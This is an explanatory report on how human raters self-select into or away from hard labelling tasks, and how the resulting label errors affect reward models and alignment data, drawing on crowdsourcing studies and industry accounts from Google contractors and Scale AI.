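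Many raters also gave up on the harder task, with 657 returning it unfinished and 216 completing it. For the easier task, 30 returned it and 224 completed it. Returns of the harder task were more common in the groups whose remaining members did best, which Kummerfeld interprets as raters selecting themselves out. If the people who left would have done badly, their leaving improved the labels. A hard task can therefore still get good labels when many experienced raters turn it down, provided enough capable ones stay.

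Neither of the other two studies measured accuracy. Hanrahan and colleagues defined experts by Masters status, and Savage and colleagues defined them by earnings and volume. The two definitions select different people, since 75% of the high earners in Savage and colleagues' study did not have Masters status. A rater can also earn a lot by being quick at tasks that clients never check. Experience may recently have become an even weaker guide to accuracy. The Next Web cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk raters used AI models to complete their tasks, and a label from a model depends less on the skill of the rater who submits it.

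Whether this affects individual items depends on how clients group them into tasks. Suppose a client has 900 easy pairs of chatbot answers and 100 hard ones. If the client posts them as one task and the platform hands them out at random, experienced raters who accept the task get the same mix as newcomers, unless they return the hard pairs. But if the client posts the hard pairs as a separate task at the same price, experienced raters can see that they are hard and refuse the task.

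## Do raters know which tasks are too hard for them?

Clients who let raters choose their own work rely on weaker raters to skip hard tasks. The Living Library, an online research digest, describes the usual assumption that people know their own abilities better than the client does, so the client needn't pay to search for the right person. Few researchers have checked this, because it is hard to study people who turn down a task.

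None of the relevant studies used alignment data. In the closest, raters judged whether political statements were true. The others used photographs, search results, logic puzzles or computer code.

### Evidence that weaker raters leave

The study that The Living Library describes used participation records, a survey and archival data to compare people who entered a real crowdsourcing contest with people who stayed out. Stronger problem-solvers tended to enter and weaker ones tended to stay out, but the effect was only moderate. Some strong problem-solvers still stayed out, which mattered because their ideas were significantly better. A contest gives weaker people an unusually good reason to stay out, since they would probably be working for nothing. Most labelling pays everyone whose work the client accepts, so the effect there may be smaller.

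In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, Adriano and van der Hoek (2016) asked raters on Mechanical Turk whether particular lines of Java code contained a fault, a task closer to labeling a hard alignment item. To qualify, raters had to answer three of five programming questions correctly. Of the 1,698 who took the test, 648 passed, and 497 of those completed at least one task. Among 106 people who gave a reason for quitting, 69 said the task was too difficult, 11 too long and 7 too boring. Raters were much more likely to quit over difficulty when the code was longer, with lengths ranging from 7 to 78 lines. Professional developers who had passed the test were less likely to quit, and hobbyists and undergraduates made up 63% of those who quit.

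This looks like positive sorting, with better raters staying for the harder items, but nobody measured whether the people who quit would have answered wrongly. The pay was also the same for short and long code, so some people who said "too difficult" may have meant that the work wasn't worth a dollar. And 1,050 people failed the programming test. They may have misjudged their own skill, but they may also have taken the test for the dollar it paid.

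In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues tested whether raters leave when their accuracy falls below the client's standard. Raters checked descriptions of photographs, such as "the zebras have stripes", in tasks of 58 yes-or-no items. Each task included three gold items, and a rater's score was the percentage correct on the last 30 gold items. The researchers randomly assigned raters a standard of 96% or 70%. Some raters could see their score, while others learned only whether the client had accepted or rejected each task.

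When raters could see their scores, 200 of the 267 with the 96% standard stopped once they fell below it. Almost all of the 300 with the 70% standard carried on even if they fell below 96%, and they often climbed back above it. The strict standard didn't make people noticeably more careful. Average scores in the four groups ranged only from 93.3% to 95.2%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

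Raters with the 96% standard stayed significantly longer when they couldn't see their scores. So the people who left were reacting to the score the client showed them, rather than sensing unaided that they were doing badly. The score was also noisy. A rater who is right 95% of the time has about a 45% chance of making at least two mistakes on 30 gold items, which puts them below 96%. For a rater who is right 98% of the time, the chance is still about 12%. A strict standard will therefore drive out some very good raters.

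The experiment also varied the standard, not the difficulty of the items. The gold items were deliberately obvious, such as the description "a very tall sailboat" attached to a woman in a white dress, so a low score on them is a sign of inattention more than lack of ability.

### Evidence that raters misjudge themselves

Gadiraju (2017), in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, asked raters on CrowdFlower, a labelling platform later renamed Figure Eight, to judge their own performance. Each rater answered 15 logic questions from a single US school grade between Grade 5 and Grade 12, with 250 raters per grade. They then estimated how many they had got right and how they ranked against the others. Gadiraju excluded raters who had failed attention checks and divided the rest into quarters by score.

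The bottom quarter overestimated themselves by about 30 percentile points on average, while the top quarter underestimated themselves by about 4. As the questions got harder, with the average score falling from 78% at Grade 5 to 29% at Grade 12, the bottom quarter's overestimates grew and even the top quarter drifted towards overestimating themselves. This is a problem for self-selection, because raters seem to judge their own ability least accurately on the hard items, where that judgement matters most.

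Gadiraju interprets the results as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice, because checking the solution to a logic problem takes much the same skill as solving it. Part of the pattern could also arise without this effect. Suppose nobody had any idea how they had done, and everyone guessed that they were at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 47.5 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 27.5, even though the weak raters had no less insight into their performance than anyone else. The distinction makes little difference to sorting, because weak raters don't know that they should leave in either case.

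Raters in the experiment estimated their scores only after answering the questions, so it does not show that overconfidence leads people to choose tasks beyond their ability. The experiment also suggests that raters who stay through hard questions may reduce their effort. After the logic questions, everyone supplied keywords for two pictures. Adjusted for the number of raters, those who had been given the Grade 5 questions supplied 1,267 keywords for a picture of the solar system, and those given the Grade 12 questions supplied 860. A rater worn down by a hard item might therefore do worse on the next one without being counted as a quitter.

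Gadiraju then tested whether clients could use self-assessments to choose raters. 300 raters classified five tweets as positive, negative or neutral and guessed how many they had got right. Of the 110 who got at least four right, 70 also guessed their score to within one. Gadiraju invited these 70 back, and the 50 who returned classified 30 more tweets with nearly 94% accuracy. Another 50 raters, chosen by test score alone, were about 78% accurate, even though the two groups had done almost equally well on the test. Some of this gap may be because the first group was more diligent, since its members had to answer an email and return later, while the second group carried straight on.

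A second experiment avoided this problem. A hundred raters compared car advertisements with their photographs, looking for undeclared damage or a false mileage. The first three advertisements were the test, and everyone then did ten more. The 64 raters who scored at least 70% on the test averaged 84% on the other ten. Of these 64, the 49 who had also guessed their score to within one averaged 89.6%, so the other 15 averaged only about 66%.

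Everybody the tweet test excluded for a bad estimate of their score must have guessed too low, because someone who gets four out of five right can overestimate by at most one. So the method mostly can't work by removing overconfident raters. Perhaps the excluded raters had been guessing at the tweets, got lucky and knew it. If so, some weak raters know they are weak, and a client can find out by asking them. The self-assessment rule also shrinks the pool. It cut the share of raters who passed from 37% to about 23% in the first experiment and from 64% to 49% in the second. Raters who don't know the rule may also exaggerate their scores in the hope of getting in.

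### The raters who leave no labels

Task abandonment means previewing or starting a task and leaving without submitting it. It is a hidden form of selection because the client normally sees only the labels of the people who finished.

In *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), Han, Roitero and colleagues got round this by recording what raters did at each step. Raters on Figure Eight judged how relevant eight documents were to a search topic. They submitted 7,067 tasks and abandoned 11,563, about two-thirds of them before judging any documents. The researchers compared raters' judgements, including those made before abandoning a task, with experts' judgements on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Submitted tasks scored 0.74 and abandoned ones 0.33.

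The most useful evidence comes from 812 raters who finished some topics and abandoned others. They did about as well on the topics they finished as raters who never abandoned a topic, and about as badly on the topics they abandoned as raters who never finished any. This suggests that abandonment can match raters to the topics they are good at, as well as remove raters who are bad at everything.

It is less clear whether these raters knew their own limits. The software didn't let them submit work that failed its quality checks, which explains some of the difference between submitted and abandoned work. On one topic that Han and colleagues considered especially hard, 39% of abandonments came after the rater had judged all eight documents, failed the checks and started again, compared with 9% across all topics. Many raters seem to have realized this topic was too hard for them only after failing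 the checks.

Most people in studies of misinformation left too early to find out how hard the task was. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,742 people started a task that paid $2 for judging the truthfulness of 11 political statements. Of these, 2,065 left, 375 failed a quality check and 302 finished. Nearly all of those who left did so by the end of the first statement.

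An earlier study, *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), used the same statements and interface but two fewer questionnaires and one fewer rating per statement. Two related studies, *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) and *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), used statements about the pandemic.

| Study | Left | Failed checks | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The COVID-19 Infodemic* | 87% | 4% | 9% |
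| Soprano | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* | 52% | 18% | 29% |
| *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* | 50% | 19% | 31% |

Soprano suggests the additional questions put people off. The statements were the same as in the earlier study, so harder items can't explain the increase from 52% to 75%. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, 85% of the people who left did so before judging any statement. They may have been avoiding a tedious task or one they expected to be hard, but they weren't reacting to a particular hard item.

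### Who remains

The people who finish may be more able than those who leave, or they may be more patient or less worried about rejection. The 812 raters who finished only some topics are evidence for the first explanation. Soprano's data can't settle the question, because people who left after one statement provided almost nothing to compare. Among those who finished, scores on a short reasoning test did not predict accuracy. Raters who were more confident in their judgements were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of 0.20 between confidence and the size of their errors. So even among raters who finished, confidence was not a good guide to accuracy. It is unknown whether confidence also made people more likely to stay.

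On Mechanical Turk, who stays on a task probably depends a lot on patience or willingness to accept low pay. Han and colleagues asked 100 raters there how strongly various factors influenced their decisions to abandon tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Pay averaged 4.47, completion time 4.38 and difficulty 3.34. If raters with better alternatives are also better at the work, as Hassairi's experiment suggested, quitting over pay would tend to remove the more capable raters.

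On Figure Eight, unclear instructions scored highest, at 4.01, and difficulty scored 3.74. When raters explained their decisions in their own words, 28% of those on Figure Eight mentioned threats to their accuracy record, compared with about 5% on Mechanical Turk. Nearly a third of Figure Eight raters, but almost nobody on Mechanical Turk, said they avoided subjective tasks because they couldn't tell how the client would judge their answers. For many alignment items, raters have to choose the better of two answers without a precise rule, so those who protect their records might avoid these items even when their judgement is good.

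Quality checks can also drive people away. In a separate experiment by Han and colleagues, adding checks raised abandonment from 47% to 92%, while cutting pay from $0.30 to $0.10 raised it only to 52%. The 92% includes people who failed all three of their allowed attempts, so we can't tell from it how many capable raters quit because of the checks.

### When quitting improves the match

A rater's decision to stay depends on the accuracy they think they have. Suppose a hard item pays $1 if the client accepts the label, a rejection costs the rater $0.50 in future work, and the time the item takes is worth $0.60 to them. If *p* is the rater's own estimate of the chance of acceptance, the rater stays when:

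*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $0.50 > $0.60

This works out to a *p* above about 73%. A capable rater whose labels the client would accept 80% of the time leaves if they guess 70%, while a weak rater whose real chance is 50% stays if they guess 80%. The hard item then goes to the overconfident rater, though both would have decided correctly if they had known their own accuracy.

If the client shows both raters their true acceptance rates, the capable one stays and the weak one leaves. Estimating those rates needn't take long. On a question-writing task, Hata and colleagues found that raters' accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end, often months later, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

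But accurate information doesn't help if the incentives are wrong. If the client accepts everything, both raters stay, because a bad label doesn't reduce their pay. If the capable rater's time is worth $0.80 instead of $0.60, they need an acceptance rate of about 87% to stay, and will leave even with perfect information. A skip button doesn't help much either unless raters can tell which items to skip.

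The feedback also has to come from items that are hard in the same way as the real task. A weak rater who scores 98% on obvious gold items will reasonably conclude that they are good at the job. For the two proofs, a useful gold item would need a subtle mistake that the client already knew about, and writing one takes the expertise the client is short of. Without such items, raters who skim see no reason to return the task, though a rater who notices enough to worry may return it.

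## How much accuracy is lost when weaker raters get the hardest items?

If the better raters leave hard items to weaker ones, the loss of accuracy depends on how much worse the weaker raters are on those items. The most useful data come from *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014), which analysed logs from Microsoft's internal labelling platform. The platform supplied training and test data for the company's search engine, among other things. The logs contain 250,000 answers from 3,000 raters to 2,700 multiple-choice items, though they aren't alignment data.

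Every item had at least 50 answers, and the researchers counted the majority answer as correct. They divided the raters into nine equal groups, from lowest error rate to highest, and the items into nine equal groups, from fewest errors to most.

Microsoft considered the raw error rates sensitive, so the researchers published excess error instead. For each group of items, a rater group's excess error is how many percentage points more often it erred than the best rater group did. The table gives part of the results.

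| Items | Second-best raters | Middle group | Second-worst raters | Worst raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Middle ninth | 4 | 12 | 23 | 36 |
| Hardest ninth | 19 | 29 | 39 | 50 |

The choice of rater hardly affects accuracy on the easiest items, but on the hardest, even the second-best group's error rate is 19 points higher than the best group's. A project can therefore lose a lot of accuracy on hard items just by losing its best raters.

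### Three ways to assign the same items

Suppose each group of raters has time to label one-ninth of the items, and each item gets one label. Under positive sorting, the best raters take the hardest items, the second-best take the next hardest, and so on. The excess errors, from the hardest items to the easiest, are 0, 11, 11, 11, 12, 7, 8, 6 and 4 points, for an average of 7.8 points.

Under negative sorting, the worst raters take the hardest items, and the corresponding figures are 50, 33, 25, 18, 12, 4, 3, 1 and 0, which average 16.2 (146 / 9). Under random assignment, every group of raters gets an equal share of every group of items, so the average covers all 81 combinations, including the best raters' zeros, and is 13.2 (1,068 / 81).

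The same method gives the average for each third of the items. For example, the hardest third under negative sorting averages (50 + 33 + 25) / 3, or 36.0 points.

| Assignment | All items | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best raters on hardest items | 7.8 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Random | 13.2 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 23.2 |
| Worst raters on hardest items | 16.2 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 36.0 |

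All these figures exclude the best group's own error rate. Including it would raise every row by the same amount, so the gaps between rows equal the differences in error rates.

Going from random assignment to negative sorting raises the overall error rate by only 3.0 points, which a manager might not notice, but raises it by 12.8 points on the hardest third of items. In a 9,000-item project, that means about 384 more wrong labels on the hardest 3,000 items and about 111 fewer on the rest. The overall increase is much smaller because accuracy improves on the easier items, which outnumber the hard ones. A client who checked accuracy only with easy gold items would see errors fall and conclude that the project was going well.

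Complete negative sorting is an extreme case. In a milder case, the best third of raters refuse the hardest third of items, and the other raters share those items equally. Excess error on the hardest items then rises from 23.2 to 30.0 points, which is still a substantial loss. This case is probably closer to what happens when skilled raters leave for better-paid work.

Random assignment also adds 15.9 points of error on the hardest third of items compared with positive sorting, and negative sorting adds a smaller amount on top of that. A developer who only replaces negative sorting with random assignment therefore gets less than half the reduction in error on these items that positive sorting would give.

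### Why extra votes can fail

Clients often ask several raters to label the same item and take the majority answer. This works if raters are right more often than wrong and make mistakes independently. For items with two possible answers, *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives a guarantee for majority voting that requires an average accuracy above one-half.

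The worst Microsoft group does not meet this condition on the hardest items. Its error rate is 50 points above the best group's, so it must err at least half the time. Suppose the best raters get 10% of these items wrong, a figure chosen for illustration. The worst raters then get 60% wrong, and a random draw from the whole pool gets 38% wrong. If *e* is the chance that one rater errs, the chance that at least three out of five do is:

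10*e*³(1 − *e*)² + 5*e*⁴(1 − *e*) + *e*⁵

For the worst group, this comes to 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08, or about 68%. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong with different numbers of votes.

| Who votes | One vote | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 10% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Random draw from the pool | 38% | 28% | 11% |
| Worst group | 60% | 68% | 85% |

If all the votes come from the worst group of raters, a client who pays for 25 labels instead of one gets a less accurate answer and probably trusts it more. If raters are drawn at random, accuracy improves slowly with more votes. The calculation assumes all the hardest items are equally hard. In practice, the worst raters would probably be right more often than not on some of them, so extra votes would improve the labels on those items and worsen the rest.

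Average accuracy can also rise while most hard items get worse when an AI model takes a majority vote over its own answers, although repeated answers from one model are not votes from different people. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) asked two small models each of 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times. Majority voting gave lower expected accuracy than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because a minority of questions improved a great deal.

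Votes also fail when raters share a misunderstanding, because adding more raters who misunderstand the task in the same way doesn't correct the label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined alignment data in which 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. It found that raters had misread the task and judged the whole conversation instead of only the model's final response.

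### How far to trust the Microsoft figures

Abraham and colleagues counted the majority answer as correct, so their data can't show which items most raters got wrong, and any rater who got such an item right was marked wrong. The raters who scored best on the hardest items may therefore be, in part, the ones who agreed most with everyone else.

The researchers also grouped raters by their errors on whichever items they happened to answer. A skilled rater who took mostly hard items could end up in a weak group, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. But the researchers used the same answers to form the groups and to measure each group's error rate. Some raters probably landed in the worst group through bad luck, and their unlucky answers inflated its error rate. It's hard to say which of these opposing effects is larger.

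The three-way comparison also assumes that raters' error rates stay the same when the mix of items changes. But in Gadiraju's experiment, people who had just answered hard logic questions put less effort into the next task, so raters who saw only hard items might do worse than these figures suggest.

The main pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Abraham and colleagues found large differences between raters on hard items and small ones on easy items, whether they used five groups or nine. They then designed a rule for when to stop collecting answers, which gives good raters more weight on hard items.

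### What the errors do to a reward model

Errors in alignment data matter only if training passes them on. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the expected training penalty on an item as:

(1 − ρ) × penalty against the correct label + ρ × penalty against a wrong label

Here ρ is the chance that the item's label is wrong. When ρ is high, the wrong label has more influence on training than the correct one.

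Under the Bradley–Terry formula, wrong labels weaken the preference a reward model learns, and reverse it once they are in the majority. For many similar pairs with the same error rate ρ, the penalty is lowest when the better answer scores ln((1 − ρ) / ρ) points higher than the worse one. That lead is 2.2 points when 10% of labels are wrong, 0.5 when 38% are wrong, and zero at 50%. When 60% are wrong, the worse answer leads by 0.4.

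The effect of labeling errors depends on where they fall. Suppose two projects each label 10,000 pairs of answers and get 1,000 wrong. In both, 1,500 of the pairs concern laboratory techniques that could be dangerous. In the first project, the errors fall at random, so about 10% of the labels on each subject are wrong, and the reward model learns the right preference on all of them. The second project assigns the laboratory pairs to weak raters, who get 900 of them (60%) wrong, while only 100 of the other 8,500 labels are wrong.

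Both projects are 90% accurate. The second project's reward model is better on ordinary subjects but learns to give higher scores to the more dangerous laboratory answers, and the chat model then learns to produce them. If the developer's test labels come from the same raters, the reward model will also appear to do well on laboratory questions.

Reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels with random errors and tested them on clean data. With half the training labels replaced at random, accuracy on one benchmark was 75.7%, compared with 84.3% for a model trained without added errors. Accuracy on safety questions stayed between 74.3% and 89.5% in every condition except when all the labels were random. These results suggest that random errors are tolerable when plenty of correct safety labels remain,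 but they are little evidence about a project whose safety labels are mostly wrong.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) compared random label errors with errors concentrated in particular pairs. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 pairs after swapping some of the labels. In one version, the swaps affected the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps between the two answers, and in another, the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu then counted how often training on the swapped labels instead of the originals changed which answer the smaller of two reward models preferred on the test pairs.

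| Labels swapped | Preferences changed |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| 30% with the largest gaps | 23% |
| 30% with the smallest gaps | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest pairs did nearly as much damage as swapping half of all the labels at random, which makes them all meaningless. This is a little surprising, since wrong labels cause the largest corrections where the reward model was confidently right, usually on easy pairs. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. That's plausible, because a model learns very little from correct labels on easy pairs once it gets such pairs right, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

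The experiment also overstates the effect sorting would have, because Wu swapped every label on the closest pairs, and even very weak raters would get many of them right. The original labels were far from perfect, too. When Wu asked 50 people to label some of the same data, they agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time.

Ordinary checks could miss errors like these. When Wu swapped 10% of labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, although the reward model's preference flipped on 11% of test pairs. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers from a chat model. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, yet the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew.

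Methods designed to tolerate random errors may not cope with patterned ones. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers swapped labels so that training favoured shorter answers. When they swapped at least 20% of the labels, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than the standard method it was meant to improve on. Another method held up better, so some corrections can still help with patterned errors. But errors that arise because raters didn't understand an item may be harder to correct, since misunderstanding is harder to measure than answer length.

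### How much harm labels depend on the raters

None of these training experiments concentrated errors on safety items. The nearest evidence on safety labels comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters were therefore not matched to items, but the data do show how a different mix of raters would change the labels.

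The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. If sorting sent these raters a larger share of safety items, the labels would become more permissive. Extra votes from the same raters wouldn't fix this, because they mostly differ from the other raters in one direction.

The 18.6% figure may be too high. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from the full pool, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent raters, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters changed 11.3% of verdicts. The two counts together make 18.7%, so the published figure may come from adding them. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so the share would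 probably be lower on ordinary safety data.

Inconsistent raters may still be accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's scores. But prompts on the same theme can range from mild to severe, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them could look inconsistent, while someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 would look very consistent.

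Some inconsistencies are harder to defend, such as one rater giving 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

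### Can developers leave out the hard items?

If hard items attract bad labels, a developer could train on only the easy ones. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, using a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They called a pair easy if its two answers had a large score gap. Training on easier pairs consistently worked better than training on harder ones, even when the score estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often worked as well as training on the full dataset, or better.

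That would make negative sorting much less worrying, since a developer could do without the badly labelled items. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also found that leaving out difficult examples improved training across four models and two datasets. The improvement was larger on the dataset known to contain wrong labels, so hard examples may do harm partly because their labels are wrong. If so, better raters might make those examples useful.

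Other results suggest that hard pairs are worth keeping. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), training on the hardest 10% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. Three of its four datasets were synthetic, so the hard pairs may not have had the errors that weak human raters would make. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that easier pairs gave better results under standard training, but argued that hard pairs are valuable with a different training method. It also cited evidence that removing difficult pairs can hurt performance on tests of trustworthiness. A developer who drops hard items to improve general helpfulness could therefore lose some of the examples that matter most for safety.

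In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested selecting items by rater agreement. Fifty raters compared each pair of clips of a simulated figure trying to stand, walk or run. The researchers then trained the figure on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. A score of 1 means the figure performed as well as one trained directly on the true goal.

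| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 that raters agreed on most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 that raters agreed on least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement were the least useful in all three tasks. But the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than a random selection on standing and walking, and their small advantage on running was within the normal variation between runs. Leaving out contested items brought no meaningful gain, perhaps because they contain information that the obvious ones lack. But each label in this experiment was the majority vote of 50 people, and a contested item with a single label from a weak rater could be much less useful.

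## Who labels the difficult and harmful items for AI companies?

Public accounts of real alignment projects show items reaching people who weren't qualified to judge them. Google stopped some raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise, and the labelling company Scale AI reportedly staffed a programme for specialists without checking anyone's degree. The accounts contain no clear case of negative sorting, in which weaker raters end up with the harder items.

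These cases come from alignment work, unlike most of the crowdsourcing research. But several are based on leaked documents and interviews with a few raters, and none compares raters' skill with the difficulty of the items they labelled.

### When Google's raters could no longer skip

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, employs raters to assess answers from Google's Gemini models. Until December 2024, its guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or maths. In an example from Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, a rater with no scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology.

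That month, GlobalLogic passed on a new rule from Google that raters could no longer skip a prompt for being too difficult. TechCrunch saw the internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes it: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

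One rater objected that the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

This is a forced mismatch rather than negative sorting, because the new rule sends a cardiology prompt to whoever is next in line, which is close to random assignment with respect to expertise. That can still hurt label quality on hard items, as the Microsoft figures showed.

How much the old rule helped depended on how reliably unqualified raters used it. Suppose 5% of raters are specialists who can judge the cardiology prompt and always accept it, and software offers the prompt to raters at random until somebody accepts.

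| Unqualified raters who skip | Labels from specialists | Raters offered the prompt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 |
| Half | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 34% | 6.9 |
| All | 100% | 20 |

Skipping greatly improves the match between raters and prompts only if nearly every unqualified rater skips, and then each prompt goes to many raters before one labels it. That delay would give a company a reason to restrict skipping, though Google didn't mention it in its public statement. Raters may be better at knowing when to skip a cardiology prompt than a flawed proof, since most people know whether they have studied medicine.

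Google made two points in its defence. The first was that raters assess style and format as well as content, so someone who knows no medicine can still give useful feedback on layout. That works if Google keeps the scores for layout and accuracy separate. If raters have to pick one overall winner, they may choose the better-presented answer even when its medical advice is wrong. The notes could help Google discount such ratings, but Google didn't say in its statement what happens to the notes.

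Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. If so, one bad label wouldn't teach Gemini a wrong preference. But many bad labels could lead Google to overestimate the quality of Gemini's medical answers and release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Raters were judging unfamiliar subjects well before the rule changed. In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed contract workers who rated answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, and obtained documents about their tasks. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes Bloomberg's finding that raters without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. These raters worked for other contractors, Appen and Accenture, and Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors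 say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that they earned as little as $14 an hour. Even a pharmacist may not be able to check a dose properly in three minutes, so better matching alone might not have fixed these labels.

### Degrees without matching

GlobalLogic has a tier for more qualified raters. *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* (Outlook Business) reports that the company had long used "generalist raters" on Google's search engine, and that in 2023 it began working on Google's AI products with a group it called "super raters". *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that generalists start at $16 an hour and super raters earn $20 or more, usually because they have a master's degree or doctorate.

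Fraizer reports that super raters do the same kind of work as the other group. If that's right, Google pays at least a few dollars an hour extra for qualifications but doesn't use them to match raters to items, such as by giving super raters the harder prompts.

A degree is also weak evidence that someone can judge a particular prompt. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade. That experience was relevant to grading and rewriting AI answers, which Levario often did, but it wouldn't help much with prompts about cardiology.

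The pay is well below the average for Americans with comparable qualifications. If the argument about reservation wages is right, $20 an hour should put off the specialists with the best alternatives and leave the hard prompts to people with fewer options. This is the closest the Google cases come to negative sorting. But GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of raters in early 2025, so many didn't leave by choice, and Fraizer has no figures on whether those who left were more accurate than those who stayed.

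### An expert programme without checks

Scale AI intended its Bulba Experts programme to use specialists in relevant fields to train Google's models. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors, that spam had flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents described the spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Landymore summarises the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

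A former queue manager, whose job was to review and approve the work, told Inc. that clients required raters with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. Many spammers still got paid. Some of the spammers Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything.

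By Inc.'s account, screening failed because nobody enforced the degree requirement, which should have narrowed the pool of raters. There may also have been some negative sorting, if the pay mainly attracted careless raters. One former contributor told Inc. that "people made so much money". But Landymore doesn't compare this with Scale's ordinary projects, where spam may have been just as common. Raters didn't always choose where they worked, either. The queue manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group.

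Scale's safeguards could also have caught some kinds of spam and missed others. Anyone can spot gibberish, but it takes a lawyer to notice a fluent, wrong explanation of contract law, and the programme was reportedly short of real experts. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, which detects text written by ChatGPT but doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Other memos called for denying or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would shut out qualified people along with the spammers. Landymore doesn't report an error rate for the labels that Google received, so it's unclear how much harm the spam did.

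A sample of someone's work is harder to fake than an unchecked degree. Surge AI, another labelling company, says it used work samples to choose people to write maths problems for OpenAI. It already had hundreds of raters with technical degrees, but it still had a qualified rater review each newcomer's first five problems, and only those whose problems passed joined the team. This is Surge's own account, and simple arithmetic problems are far easier to check than medical answers.

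Developers disclose so little about their raters that it is hard to tell whether the companies that now recruit specialists check credentials better than Bulba Experts reportedly did.

### The small groups behind early alignment data

The best-documented projects date from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. OpenAI's researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking tests and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies, but they made the final choice subjectively.

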